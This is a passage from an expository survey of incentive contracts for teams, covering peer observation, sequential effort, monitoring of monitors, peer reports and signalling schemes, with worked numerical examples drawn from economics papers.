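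If the firm wants a guarantee, worthless reports would raise its cost to 6, with 4 paid to one member and 2 to the other. Members would like this outcome, but each has a reason to undermine it. The process is easiest to follow if the firm can pay a bonus for a good report or for a successful project, but can't make a bonus depend on both.

1. With worthless reports, neither member knows who will get the 4, so each expects 3 on average.
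2. If one member raises his accuracy to just above 57%, an individual contract for him costs the firm slightly less than 4. The firm gives him that contract and pays his colleague 2.
3. The colleague can take his place by being a little more accurate. At 60%, for example, the individual contract pays 3 on average, which is still better than 2.
4. The competition continues until both reports are two-thirds accurate. An individual contract then pays 2, the same as the contract that the less visible member would get, so nobody gains by going further.

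Each member ends up with 2, so the firm pays 4 to guarantee effort, the same as if it had relied on trust. Camboni and Porcellacchia call this the transparency trap. When the firm can combine the two measures in one bonus, members may choose their accuracy partly at random, but they are still no better off than if the firm had relied on trust. This result holds only if efforts are sufficiently complementary, as they are in the benchmark.

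Changing one's visibility usually takes some effort, and the firm may then lose or gain from fearing mistrust. Members' payoffs, net of this effort, are the same whether the firm fears mistrust or can rely on trust, so the firm does better in whichever case members waste less of it. If members are highly visible to begin with, trusting ones would put effort into hiding, so the firm does better when it fears mistrust. If members are hard to observe at first and becoming visible takes a lot of effort, the firm does better when it can rely on trust.

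Both members would gain by agreeing to stay hidden, which may be one reason employees sometimes oppose surveillance collectively even though individuals try to attract their manager's attention. Camboni and Porcellacchia see self-promotion at work as a sign of the trap. That is plausible if self-promotion helps a manager tell who is working. But a shirker can promote himself too, and if he succeeds, his manager's impression becomes less accurate. The model excludes this kind of self-promotion, because a member can change how accurate his report is but can't bias it in his favor.

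The firm might also decide how closely to watch each person. In a 2023 draft of their paper, Camboni and Porcellacchia find that it should then watch identical members unequally. It watches those with individual contracts most closely, because it has no other measure to base their pay on. Among the rest, if efforts are complementary enough, it watches higher-ranked members more closely and also pays them more. In *Monitoring Teams*, close monitoring goes with low markups instead, because the monitoring protects a costly member from his colleagues' shirking, so his bonus needs to compensate him less for that risk.

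## What members can see of each other's effort

People who work side by side often know who is slacking long before their employer could find out. They may be unable to prove it, and perhaps nobody asks them. Winter showed that the employer can still benefit from what they know, because a member who sees a colleague shirk can shirk in response.

### When one member acts after another

*Optimal incentives for sequential production processes* (Winter, 2006) studies teams whose members act in turn. In the two-member benchmark, suppose member 2 sees whether member 1 worked before deciding whether to work himself. The principal still sees only whether the project succeeds.

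Let member 2's bonus be 2, plus the usual tiny extra. If member 1 worked, member 2's effort raises the chance of success from 1/2 to 1, which just repays its cost. If member 1 shirked, the same effort raises the chance only from 1/4 to 1/2, so member 2 shirks too. Member 1 can foresee both responses. With a bonus of b, he gets b − 1 by working and b/4 by shirking, so he works if

b ≥ 1/(1 − 1/4) = 4/3.

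When the second member sees the first's effort before choosing his own, the total cost is 3.33. When they choose simultaneously, it costs 6 to guarantee effort and 4 to merely permit it. A member who shirks in the simultaneous version only halves the chance of success, because his colleague still works. If the first member shirks where the second can see it, the second shirks too, and the chance of success falls by three quarters.

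Winter's guarantee depends on subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires each member's plan to be best for him after anything he might see. Without this requirement, joint shirking would still be an equilibrium, because member 2 could plan to shirk whatever he saw, even though he would work if he saw member 1 working.

In a team of n where everyone sees all the choices made before his own, the i-th member to act needs a bonus of

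c / (1 − α^(n−i+1)).

The exponent counts the member himself and everyone after him, since they would all shirk if he did. The four employees in the hiring example would get bonuses of 1.07, 1.14, 1.33 and 2. A good hire would need to be worth only about 5.9 to justify them, compared with 32 under public contracts when no employee sees another's effort.

| Members | Equal bonuses that permit effort, nobody sees | Public guarantee, nobody sees | Guarantee when each sees all earlier choices |
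|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 6 | 14 | 4.48 |
| 4 | 8 | 30 | 5.54 |
| 10 | 20 | 2,046 | 11.61 |

With these values, the members' rents never add up to more than about 1.61, however large the team.

Later members earn more because fewer people can react to what they do. Nobody acts after the last member, so he needs the full bonus of 2. The first to act gets the smallest bonus because his effort leads everyone else to work, whereas the simultaneous ranking puts the largest bonus first.

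The principal may be able to choose who acts when. Winter's 2024 lectures show that she should put members with low effort costs last, where the markup is highest. If two members have costs of 3 and 1, she pays 3 × 4/3 + 1 × 2 = 6 with the low-cost member last and 7.33 with the order reversed. She should also leave the most important tasks until late. If a shirker completes one task a quarter of the time and the other half the time, the bonuses total 2.48 when the task with the lower completion rate comes last and 3.14 when it comes first. Many projects don't allow this choice, such as hiring, where a firm has to interview candidates before making an offer.

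None of this works if efforts are substitutable. In an example from the same lectures, the first of three members to work adds 1/3 to the chance of success, the next adds 1/6 and the last adds 1/12. A member needs a bonus of 12 to work if both of the others do, but only 3 if neither does. With a bonus of 12, he works whatever he sees the others do, so they have no reason to fear that he will shirk if they do. Every member gets 12, whatever order they work in and whether or not they can see each other's effort.

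### Who should see whom

*Transparency and incentives among peers* (Winter, 2010) compares different patterns of who can see whose effort. The principal now only needs everyone working to be one possible equilibrium, and she relies on one in which each member works unless he sees somebody shirk. If one member shirks, everyone who sees it shirks too, then everyone who sees them, and so on. In the benchmark, a member whose shirking would lead m others to shirk needs a bonus of c/(1 − α^(m+1)).

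| Who sees whom, in a team of three | Bonuses | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody sees anyone | 2, 2, 2 | 6 |
| Members 2 and 3 both see member 1 | 1.14, 2, 2 | 5.14 |
| Member 3 sees members 1 and 2 | 1.33, 1.33, 2 | 4.67 |
| Member 2 sees member 1, and member 3 sees member 2 | 1.14, 1.33, 2 | 4.48 |
| Everyone sees all earlier choices | 1.14, 1.33, 2 | 4.48 |

One observer lowers a member's bonus from 2 to 1.33, and a second lowers it only a little further, to 1.14. Total bonuses are therefore lower when one person sees two colleagues than when two people watch the same one. In a chain, such as a production line, each worker sees only the person before him. Total bonuses are the same as under full visibility, because member 3 learns about member 1 from what member 2 does.

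The chain alone does not guarantee that everybody works. Suppose everybody on it expects everybody else to shirk. If member 3 unexpectedly saw member 2 working, he would still assume that member 1 had shirked, so he would shirk too. Member 2 would foresee this and shirk even after seeing member 1 work, so member 1 would have no reason to work. Letting member 3 see both of the others removes this equilibrium.

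An office layout usually changes only the likelihood that people notice each other. In Winter (2006), *Co-location and Incentives*, the working version of the 2010 article, each member sees each earlier one with probability q. Any increase in q lowers the cost of permitting effort. In a team of two, the member who acts first must be paid 4/(2 + q) to permit effort. Guaranteeing effort requires paying him 4/(1 + 2q), because he must be willing to work even if his colleague would shirk when unable to see him.

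| Chance that member 2 sees member 1 | Total to permit effort | Total to guarantee it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 6 |
| 25% | 3.78 | 4.67 |
| 50% | 3.60 | 4 |
| 100% | 3.33 | 3.33 |

Occasional glimpses are worth much more to a principal who fears mistrust than to one who doesn't.

Winter offers this as one argument for open-plan offices and shared project rooms. He doesn't claim it is the main one, since people who sit together also coordinate better and learn from each other, and he acknowledges complaints about privacy and distraction. The theory's more distinctive contribution is about who should share a room. Suppose a firm makes two products, each in two stages, and needs only one product to succeed. Each stage succeeds with probability 3/4 if the person responsible works and 1/4 if he shirks. The firm can give each product its own room or each stage its own room. In every room, one person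 sees the other's effort before choosing his own.

When people working on the same product share a room, the threat to slack if a neighbour slacks works because their efforts are complementary. The bonuses are 4.57 for whoever acts first in each room and 6.10 for the other, or 21.3 in total. If people at the same stage share a room instead, someone who sees his neighbour slacking has more reason to work, because his own product now matters more. All four then need a bonus of 6.10, for a total of 24.4.

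Extra information can also raise the bonus a member needs. Winter's lecture slides on peer information describe a team in which member 2 sees member 1, and the other members learn something only if both of them shirk. With four members and α = 0.6, member 1 would need a bonus of 1.56 if the others never learned anything, because member 2 would shirk after seeing him shirk. When the others can learn that both shirked, member 2 would work to keep them from finding out. Member 1 would then need a bonus of 2.5, because he could rely on member 2 to work even if he shirked.

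### How a pay rise can reduce effort

The threat works only if member 2 would actually shirk in response, and a larger bonus can remove his reason to shirk. *Incentive Reversal* (Winter 2009) studies cases where raising everyone's reward reduces the number of people who work.

In the two-member sequence with bonuses of 1.5 and 2.1, member 2 works only if member 1 did. Member 1 therefore gets 0.5 by working (1.5 − 1) and 0.375 by shirking (1.5/4), so both work. A second case raises the bonuses to 1.8 and 4.1.

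1. If member 1 shirks, member 2's effort still adds 1/4 to the chance of success. That is now worth 4.1/4 = 1.025 to him, slightly more than its cost, so he works whatever he sees.
2. Member 1 knows that he can rely on member 2. He gets 1.8 − 1 = 0.8 by working and 1.8/2 = 0.9 by shirking.
3. Member 1 shirks, and the chance of success falls from 1 to 1/2.

Member 2 is slightly worse off too. His bonus has almost doubled, but he now gets it only half the time, so his expected payoff falls from 1.1 to 1.05. If a success is worth 20, the principal's expected payoff falls from 16.4 to 7.05.

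Raising every member's bonus by the same modest percentage can be enough to make one of them stop working. In Winter's slides on incentive reversal, a shirker completes his task 90% of the time and the bonuses are 5.5 and 11. Raising both by 15% makes member 1 stop working.

Reversal can occur only when members' efforts are complementary. Under the original bonuses, member 2 must want to work if member 1 does but not otherwise, so his effort must add more alongside member 1's than it would alone. Winter proves that a team with interchangeable members is immune to reversal only if each additional working member never adds more than the one before. If each always adds more, raising everyone's pay can take a team from full effort to a single working member. In the benchmark with three members, raising bonuses of 1.2, 1.4 and 2.1 to 1.9, 1.9 and 8.1 leaves only the third member working.

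The principal could avoid this by paying the early members more too. In the two-member example, member 1 would work again if paid more than 2. Raising late members' bonuses is risky if the principal doesn't check what was motivating the early ones. A conscientious colleague who would never slack off creates the same problem as an overpaid one.

Winter applies the idea to a fund-raiser who approaches donors in turn and needs to reach a fixed sum. If she makes the cause so attractive that late donors would give regardless, early donors may leave the giving to them. Laboratory tests of reversal include *Can higher rewards lead to less effort?* by Klor, Kube and colleagues (2014), who note that making the work easier can have the same effect as raising bonuses.

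### Inspection by the principal

A principal may also be able to check on members herself. Gershkov and Winter (2014), in *Formal vs. Informal Monitoring in Teams*, the working version of their 2015 article, model a team in which the principal can do this and members can also see each other's effort. Members act in a fixed order, and a member sees each earlier colleague's effort with probability q. The principal can buy a report on any member. A report with 50% accuracy costs nothing, and each further improvement costs more than the last. She announces the accuracy of each report before anyone works.

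The principal again does best with a combined contract, which pays a member only if his report is good and the project succeeds. Let P be the chance of success if everyone works, Q the chance if this member shirks and the others react, e his effort cost, and π the accuracy of his report. His expected pay is then

e × πP / [πP − (1 − π)Q].

In the two-member benchmark, P is 1. If nobody can see a member, Q is 1/2, and a report with 80% accuracy lowers his expected pay from 2 to 1.14, as in the earlier example. If a colleague always sees him, Q is 1/4, and the same report lowers it only from 1.33 to 1.07. A principal who had to pay 0.5 for the report would therefore buy it only for the unseen member.

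Visibility among colleagues therefore replaces some inspection, even though the colleagues never tell the principal anything. Inspection makes a shirker less likely to be paid, so it adds less when his colleagues' reactions have already lowered his chances. In a team of identical members, the principal inspects members who work later more closely because fewer colleagues can react to them. Nobody can react to the last member, so visibility doesn't change how closely she inspects him.

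When members' efforts are substitutes, a member who sees a colleague shirk has at least as much reason to work as before. Shirking therefore doesn't spread, and neither Q nor the best level of inspection depends on what members can see.

Gershkov and Winter also find that substitutable efforts call for closer inspection. The earlier experiment's teams of three illustrate why, if we treat their output as a chance of success. Both teams are certain to succeed when everyone works, but one shirker lowers the chance to 80% when efforts are substitutable and 65% when they are complementary. If effort costs each member 1 and members cannot see each other's effort, an 80% accurate report saves 3.75 in pay per member of the substitutable team (from 5 to 1.25) and 1.66 per member of the complementary one. The abstract of *Formal versus informal monitoring in teams* states the opposite, but the proposition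 and its proof support closer inspection under substitution. The proof compares projects with the same chance of success under full effort. It also seems to need the same chance under no effort, as in these two teams, since otherwise one shirker might reduce the chance of success more in the substitutable team.

### If members misjudge each other or make deals

Glimpses in these models can be rare but are never wrong, and errors could cause more trouble than rarity does. Suppose member 2's impression of member 1 is right 90% of the time, and member 2 is certain that member 1 works. If member 1 looks idle, member 2 assumes he misread the situation and keeps working. Member 1 could then shirk without any reaction, so he again needs a bonus of 2. If member 2 is instead certain that member 1 shirks, he dismisses any sign of effort, and joint shirking is again an equilibrium unless the principal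 pays 6.

That conclusion assumes a certainty that few colleagues have. Suppose one person in ten always shirks, whatever his pay. When member 1 looks idle, member 2 should now think there is a 50% chance that he really is, which is enough to make member 2 shirk at a bonus of 2.1. Anyone in member 1's position who doesn't always shirk then has a reason to work for 1.5. The threat works again, though only as one equilibrium among others. Its drawback is that member 1 will sometimes look idle when he is working, and member 2 will then shirk for no good reason.

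Deals between the members are less of a worry. If they could make binding agreements and pay each other, they would act like one person doing both tasks, who would need a bonus of only 2.67 to work on both. The sequential bonuses add up to 3.33, so the pair would still choose to work. If member 1 shirks and member 2 works anyway, member 1 gains about 0.33 but member 2 loses about 1, so member 1 can't pay him enough to make up for the loss. The same holds in a benchmark team of any size, because the sequential bonuses always add up to more than one person would need to work on all the tasks.

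### Partners who work in turn

Visibility can also help a team that has no principal. Holmström's impossibility result concerned members who choose their effort simultaneously and share the whole output. Strausz (1999), *Efficiency in sequential partnerships*, shows that if partners see what earlier partners did, a rule that divides the whole output among them can make efficient work the only equilibrium outcome, even if they couldn't prove in court what they saw.

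The earlier example, with output e₁ + e₂ and effort costs of e²/2, shows how this is possible. Suppose member 1 acts first, and the contract pays 0.5 to member 2 and the rest to member 1 if output reaches 2. If output falls short, member 1 gets all of it. Member 2's payment just covers the cost of an effort of 1. If member 1's effort is below 1, member 2 would need an effort above 1 to reach the target, which would cost him more than 0.5, so he does nothing. Member 1 then gets only his own output, and his payoff is below 0.5. With an effort of 1, he would get 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.

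Unlike in the simultaneous case, member 2 knows who caused a shortfall, and his reaction makes a small shortfall large. Nobody has to pay a fine or give money to an outsider. In this simple version, member 1 gets the whole surplus, which member 2 might not agree to without a fixed payment from member 1.

Strausz finds that his rule still works when there is noise or sabotage, when members form coalitions, and when partners know only part of what happened earlier. It also works when members can renegotiate. In the example, suppose member 1 puts in 0.9 and then persuades member 2 to put in 1 after all, for a new payment of 0.5. Member 1 keeps 1.9 − 0.5 = 1.4, and his effort costs him 0.405, so he ends up with 0.995, slightly less than if he had put in 1 from the start.

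### Who monitors the monitor

All these schemes also assume that members can see each other's work without trying. If looking takes even a little effort, a member who is sure that his colleague works has no reason to look, so his colleague can shirk unnoticed. Alchian and Demsetz had the same problem of giving their specialist monitor a reason to look, and solved it by making him the owner.

Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, proposes a contract for a monitor who isn't the owner and whose observations are private and take effort. Rahman's 2010 draft starts with Ann, a restaurant owner who hires Bob to check each night that the till matches the bills. If she pays him for reporting a mismatch, he will report one without counting, and if she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to count. She solves this by secretly taking money from the till on some nights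 and paying Bob only if his report matches what she did.

A principal can have one team member, Robinson, monitor another, Friday. On 90% of occasions she privately tells Friday to work, and on the other 10% she privately tells him to shirk. When she asks Robinson to monitor, she pays him 1.11 if he correctly reports that Friday worked and 10 if he correctly reports that Friday shirked. Looking earns Robinson 2 on average, which leaves him 1 if looking costs 1. Reporting without looking also earns him 1 on average, whichever report he makes, so a tiny extra payment makes looking the better choice. The principal needn't have him monitor every time, but if he monitors on a quarter of occasions, Friday needs a payment of 4 when Robinson confirms his effort.

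The principal loses Friday's work on the test days, but she could instead have him do something harmless that only an attentive observer would notice, such as changing the colour of his socks, as Rahman suggests. Rarer tests need larger rewards, so if only one instruction in a hundred is a test, Robinson must get 100 for spotting it. American airports similarly superimpose images of bombs on baggage inspectors' screens.

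Rahman argues that making Robinson the owner, as Alchian and Demsetz advised, would be a mistake here. Robinson would have to pay Friday from his own money after the work was done, so he would never confirm that Friday had done it.

The contract is vulnerable to collusion. If Friday tells Robinson what he was told to do, Robinson can give the right report without looking, and Friday can shirk. Rahman replies that not sharing this information is still an equilibrium. This is a weaker guarantee than those elsewhere in this literature. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, adds that the principal and Friday could also make a corrupt deal.

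Adding a monitor for each monitor doesn't solve this either. Strulovici considers a chain in which each monitor can accuse the one before him of making a false accusation, or accept a bribe to keep quiet. Suppose an honest investigation exposes a false accuser half the time. The fine for a false accusation must then be at least twice the reward for making one, or monitors will accuse people blindly. But a monitor facing that fine would pay a bribe of up to the full amount to avoid it, so the next monitor's reward for exposing him must be at least as large as the fine. Rewards therefore at least double with each monitor, and a reward of 1 for the first grows to more than 1,000 for the eleventh. Strulovici proves that if rewards have any upper limit and investigations can fail, monitors who care only about money will never investigate honestly.

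## Letting members choose contracts or report shirkers

A member may learn that a colleague shirked only after finishing his own work, when it is too late to shirk in response. The principal can still use this information by asking him to report it. She can also let members choose between contracts before they start work. In both cases, what a member reports or chooses changes somebody's bonus, and the principal can then guarantee effort at almost as low a cost as with bonuses that merely permit it. In the two-member benchmark, the bonuses total just above 4, instead of the 6 that fixed public bonuses require.

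### Reports after the work is done

In *Unique implementation of incentive contracts with many agents* (1988), Ching-To Ma had members report to the principal on one another's effort, which they could observe perfectly and at no cost. Glover explains that Ma's scheme removes the bad equilibria without raising the principal's costs, as long as every combination of efforts leads to a different distribution of results. The benchmark doesn't meet this condition, because the chance of success falls to 1/2 whichever member shirks alone, but a simple kind of report works there too.

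Suppose the principal promises each member 2.2 for a success. Member 1 can see what member 2 did. After both have chosen their effort, he may privately swap his own bonus for a contract that pays him 1 if the project fails. If he does, member 2 gets nothing.

1. If both shirked, the project fails three times in four. The swap is then worth 0.75 to member 1 and his bonus only 0.55, so he swaps.
2. If at least one of them worked, the project fails at most half the time. The swap is worth at most 0.5 and the bonus at least 1.1, so he keeps the bonus.
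3. Member 2 therefore does better by working whatever member 1 does. He gets 1.2 instead of 1.1 if member 1 works, and 0.1 instead of nothing if member 1 shirks.
4. Member 1 can rely on member 2, so he works too.

Nobody makes the swap, and the principal pays 4.4. The same steps work for any bonus above 2, so she can bring the total payment as close to 4 as she likes. Member 1 has no reason to lie, because he can accuse his colleague only by betting on failure.

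The drawback is that member 2 has to work without knowing his own contract, because his pay depends on a private choice that member 1 makes later. Yuan makes this objection to Ma's scheme and to later others that use private messages. Glover adds that many such schemes are very complicated. Some allow infinitely many messages when there are only two possible facts to report, and some remove bad equilibria only by leaving members without any best reply.

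Glover prefers a simpler scheme he developed with Arya in 1995, in which members report on themselves. In his example, two managers run separate divisions, and each bears a cost of 1 if he works. A manager gets 10 if his own division succeeds and the other fails, which happens 10% of the time whether both work or both shirk. Joint shirking is an equilibrium, and the managers prefer it to both working. A bonus of 20 would make each willing to work whatever the other did, but it would double the principal's cost.

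Each manager also forecasts his own division's result and earns a tiny reward if he is right, with slightly more for correctly forecasting a failure. A manager who worked has at least a 65% chance of success, so he forecasts success. One who shirked has a 50% chance, so the larger reward leads him to forecast failure, which reveals that he shirked. Revealing this doesn't harm him, but it raises the other manager's bonus from 10 to 20. Each manager therefore has a small incentive to work whether or not he trusts his colleague, so both work and the bonuses stay near 10.

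This scheme needs a separate result for each division. In the benchmark, the project succeeds half the time whether a member is the only one working or the only one shirking, so forecasts of the joint result couldn't distinguish the two cases.

### A reward that nobody collects

Checking on a colleague usually takes some effort and may not catch him shirking. Park and Song (2025), in *Non-Monitoring Monitoring in Teams*, show that the principal can still guarantee effort. She promises each member a bonus if the project succeeds, plus a large reward for proving that a colleague shirked. She pays the reward only if the project also succeeds.

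For example, let the bonus be 2.2 and the reward 8. Checking costs a member 0.2 and exposes a shirker half the time. Members decide simultaneously whether to work and whether to check, with these expected payoffs:

| | Colleague works | Colleague shirks |
|---|---|---|
| **Work and check** | 1.00 | 1.90 |
| **Work without checking** | 1.20 | 0.10 |
| **Shirk and check** | 0.90 | 1.35 |
| **Shirk without checking** | 1.10 | 0.55 |

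The elimination takes three steps.

1. A member who checks does better by working in both columns, because his effort makes it more likely that he can collect the reward. This rules out shirking and checking.
2. Neither way of working beats shirking without checking in both columns. But a member who works and checks 40% of the time expects 1.12 if his colleague works and 0.82 if his colleague shirks, compared with 1.10 and 0.55. This rules out shirking without checking.
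3. Members now know that nobody will shirk, so they have no reason to check.

Park and Song prove that in a team of any size with complementary efforts, the principal can have everyone work without anyone checking and without ever paying the reward. Her total payment can be as close as she likes to the cost of permitting effort. The reasoning is also shorter than under Winter's ranking, where the last of ten members relies on a chain of nine colleagues, because every member can immediately rule out shirking for himself.

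The reward must depend on success. If the principal paid it for the proof alone, a member who expected his colleague to shirk would get 4.35 by shirking and checking but only 3.90 by working and checking, so both might shirk and report each other. Threatening to withhold a shirker's pay wouldn't reduce the cost below 4, because nobody checks when everyone is expected to work.

The scheme also depends on Park and Song's assumption that a check can produce verifiable evidence against a shirker but never against someone who worked. They argue that one can catch a person neglecting his task at some moment, whereas proving that he worked would require ruling out shirking throughout the task. The assumption excludes forged evidence, which a reward of 8 would encourage.

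Members could also agree to stage an offence. If member 2 shirks while member 1 works and checks, member 2 expects 1.10 and member 1 expects 1.90. Their expected total is 3, compared with 2.40 if both work. Member 1 would have to offer member 2 only slightly more than 0.1 to shirk.

The reward also has to grow as the bonus falls. It must exceed 4.4 when the bonus is 2.2, and 20.4 when the bonus is 2.04. If a success is worth only 20 to the principal, members may doubt that she would pay the larger reward.

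### Letting one member divide the money

A report concerns work already done, but a member can also reveal what he plans to do. If he turns down an offer that would have suited him had he meant to shirk, his colleagues can infer that he means to work. Game theorists call this forward induction, which means treating someone's earlier choice as evidence of his plans, on the assumption that he had a good reason for it.

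Costas Cavounidis and Park (2025), in *Contracts From the Horse's Mouth*, apply the idea to teams. The principal promises a single sum to one member, the subcontractor, who divides it between himself and his colleagues. Suppose member 1 is the subcontractor in the two-member benchmark and the sum is 4.5.

1. Member 1 could keep everything. Member 2 would then shirk, but member 1 could work alone and expect 4.5/2 − 1 = 1.25.
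2. Suppose he keeps only 2.4 and promises 2.1 to member 2. If he then shirked, he would get at most 1.2, even if member 2 worked. Keeping everything would have been better.
3. Member 2 concludes that member 1 intends to work, so he works too.
4. Member 1 expects 2.4 − 1 = 1.4, so he prefers sharing to keeping everything.

Buffa and colleagues also gave a team leader a budget, but they did so because members couldn't see one another's contracts. Here member 2 sees the division and learns from it.

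Cavounidis and Park find that subcontracting is cheaper than Winter's scheme if the project depends heavily enough on every member's effort. The same four steps give the following totals for two members with an effort cost of 1.

| Chance that a shirker completes his task | Bonuses that permit effort | Guarantee by subcontracting | Winter's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.67 | 5.33 | 6.67 |
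| 50% | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 70% | 6.67 | 11.11 | 8.10 |

At 70%, a subcontractor can do well by keeping everything and working alone, so he would prefer to pay his colleague to work only if the sum were very large. At 25%, keeping everything is worth little to him, so giving it up proves little unless the sum is well above the minimum. The value in the running example, 50%, is the most favourable case.

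Subcontracting also leads to unequal pay. With a sum of 4.5, the subcontractor can persuade his colleague by offering barely more than 2, and keep almost 2.5.

### Choosing to collaborate

Yuan's scheme avoids both the extra cost and the unequal pay. The principal fixes the alternatives herself. In the two-member benchmark, member 1 publicly chooses between two options before anyone works:

- "Collaborate" promises each member 2.04 for a success.
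- "Monopolize" promises member 1 a bonus of 4.06 for a success and member 2 nothing.

Member 2 then decides whether to work, knowing what member 1 chose but not whether member 1 will work. If member 1 monopolizes, member 2 has no reason to work. The table gives member 1's expected payoff, then member 2's.

| Member 1's plan | Member 2 works after "collaborate" | Member 2 shirks after "collaborate" |
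|---|---|---|
| **Collaborate, then work** | 1.04, 1.04 | 0.02, 1.02 |
| **Collaborate, then shirk** | 1.02, 0.02 | 0.51, 0.51 |
| **Monopolize, then work** | 1.03, 0 | 1.03, 0 |
| **Monopolize, then shirk** | 1.015, 0 | 1.015, 0 |

1. If member 1 collaborates and then shirks, he gets at most 1.02. Monopolizing and working alone would give him 1.03, so he won't collaborate with the intention of shirking.
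2. When member 2 sees member 1 collaborate, he therefore expects him to work. Member 2 then gets 1.04 by working and 1.02 by shirking, so he works.
3. Member 1 can foresee this. Collaborating and working gives him 1.04, slightly more than the 1.03 he could get by monopolizing, so he collaborates.

The total is 4.08, and the principal can bring it as close to 4 as she likes, as long as she sets the monopoly bonus so that monopolizing is worth more than collaborating while shirking but less than working together. The 4.06 bonus is close to the larger bonus in Winter's scheme, but here nobody accepts it.

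With n members, the principal ranks them in any order, and all but the last choose publicly and simultaneously whether to collaborate or monopolize. If everyone collaborates, each member gets his target bonus. If anyone monopolizes, the highest-ranked member who did so gets a large bonus and the others get nothing. Yuan proves that when efforts are complementary and each target bonus is above the level that permits effort, suitable monopoly bonuses always exist, and with them the only outcome that survives elimination is that everyone collaborates and works.

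The four employees in the hiring example would get 2.04 each, or 8.16 in total, compared with 30 under Winter's public scheme and about 17 under private contracts. Under Yuan's conditions, the employer could offer each of the first three a monopoly bonus of 16.24.

The ranking prevents the signals from interfering with one another. A member's choice matters only if everyone above him has collaborated, and he can then expect them to work. Without such a rule, simultaneous signals can fail, and Yuan cites a game analysed by Ben-Porath and Dekel in 1992 in which players may burn money and still not cooperate. The order of the ranking doesn't affect the cost, even if members differ, whereas order matters in both Winter's scheme and subcontracting.

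### What members must infer

Yuan's theorem relies on a stronger kind of elimination than Winter's. A strategy is weakly dominated if some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. Yuan removes all such strategies step by step and shows that the order of removal doesn't affect the outcome.

This matters because of a plan that the table leaves out, in which member 2 works even if member 1 monopolizes. Working in that case would be pointless, but the plan does not lower member 2's payoff as long as member 1 collaborates, so it is only weakly dominated. If member 1 believed that member 2 would follow this plan, he would expect 4.06 − 1 = 3.06 from monopolizing and would never collaborate. The argument therefore holds only if members discard such plans and trust one another to do so.

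A bad equilibrium also remains, and it even satisfies subgame perfection, the test Winter used for members who act in turn. In this equilibrium, both members would shirk if member 1 collaborated, and each would be right to do so because the other does. Member 1 would expect only 0.51 from collaborating, so he monopolizes and works alone for 1.03. The project then succeeds half the time.

Yuan rejects this equilibrium because member 1 would be irrational to give up 1.03 and then shirk, so member 2 shouldn't expect him to. But member 2 might think that member 1 misunderstood the options or chose carelessly. With a bonus of 2.04, member 2 works only if he is at least 96% sure that member 1 will work, so a small doubt is enough to make the scheme fail.

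If a success is worth 20, the principal expects 15.92 when the scheme works and 7.97 in the bad equilibrium. Winter's scheme guarantees her 14, so she should prefer it if she thinks the bad equilibrium is more than about 24% likely.

She also has to know a shirker's chance of completing his task very precisely, because the payoffs are so close together. At these bonuses, the scheme works only if that chance is between about 49.5% and 50.2%. At 51%, monopolizing would be worth 1.07, and member 1 would choose it. At 49%, it would be worth only 0.99, slightly less than the most he could get by collaborating and shirking, and joint shirking would again be possible.

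She can widen the margin by paying more. With collaborating bonuses of 2.4 each and a monopoly bonus of 4.6, the scheme works for any chance between about 45.5% and 52.2%, and member 2 needs to be only 67% sure of member 1. The total rises to 4.8, still well below the 5.33 that the cheapest private contracts cost. This version seems more useful in practice than one that pays almost exactly 4.

Yuan suggests that some firms already let employees signal commitment in a similar way. At Buffer, a social media management company, employees can choose between about 30% more equity and $10,000 more in salary, and the company publishes everyone's choice. By February 2026, about 75% had chosen equity. The choice may show that they plan to work hard, but an employee who expects the company to succeed without his effort might also choose equity.

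### Paying people to stand aside

Members' choice of contract can also reveal whether there is work to do. In *Pay to Quit*, Park and Sohn (2026) consider a project whose parts may need repair before release. Each part has its own expert, and only that expert knows whether it is faulty. The principal sees who joins the repair effort, but not who works. If she rewards only those who join, even experts with nothing to repair will join.

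Park and Sohn propose promising a higher bonus, again paid only on success, to experts who stay out. An expert whose part is already sound then stays out. An expert who has a faulty part but intends to shirk also stays out, because his part remains faulty either way and staying out pays more. Anyone who joins must therefore be repairing his part.

The principal can make each bonus depend on who joined. When others have joined, an expert can count on their parts being sound, so his own effort matters more and he needs a smaller bonus. Park and Sohn show that this always lowers the expected cost of guaranteeing that every part ends up sound, compared with rewarding only those who join.

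They also find that the guarantee can cost more when parts are more likely to be sound from the start. Fewer parts then need repair, but the fact that an expert has joined is also weaker evidence that he is repairing anything.

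## Whom to motivate and whose payoff is maximised

Most of the schemes so far get everyone to work, but a principal may do better by paying only some members. Bernstein and Winter's principal similarly chose whom to invite, though she could see who joined. When effort is hidden, each extra worker also changes what the principal has to pay the others.

Let a success be worth 1, so that a bonus is a share of its value, and let P(S) be the chance of success when the members of group S work. A principal who counts on trust pays each member of S just enough to work alongside the rest and promises nothing to anyone else. Her payoff is

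P(S) × (1 − the sum of c_i / [P(S) − P(S without i)] over the members of S).

The total payoff is P(S) minus the effort costs of the members of S.

Suppose two identical members each have an effort cost of 0.1. The project fails if neither works, succeeds 60% of the time if one works, and succeeds 90% of the time if both do.

| Members paid | Bonus for each | Principal's payoff | Members' rents | Total payoff |
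|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The principal motivates only one member, although the total payoff is highest when two are motivated. The second member's effort would add 0.3 to the chance of success at a cost of 0.1, a net gain of 0.2. But his expected pay would be 0.9 × 0.33 = 0.3, which equals what he adds. The first member's effort would also make less difference, so his expected pay would have to rise from 0.1 to 0.3. Motivating both would therefore lower the principal's payoff by 0.2.

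When efforts are complementary, a member needs a smaller bonus to work if a colleague is working too. Suppose success is worth 1 to the principal, and its probability is 90% if both members work, 30% if only one does and zero if neither does. At an effort cost of 0.1 each, a member needs a bonus of 0.33 to work alone but only 0.17 to work alongside a colleague. The principal gets 0.2 from paying one member and 0.6 from paying both, so she pays both, which also gives the highest total payoff. At an effort cost of 0.31 each, however, she pays nobody, although joint effort would produce a total payoff of 0.28. Two bonuses would add up to 1.03, more than a success is worth, and one member working alone would need the same 1.03.

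The same contrast appears when members can choose how much effort to put in. In an example from Zuo (2024), *Optimizing Contracts in Principal-Agent Team Production*, two members' contributions add up and the principal can pay each a share of the output. The principal does best by giving one member two thirds of the output and the other nothing. If production is impossible without both members, she has to give each a positive share.

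### From nobody to everybody, or one at a time

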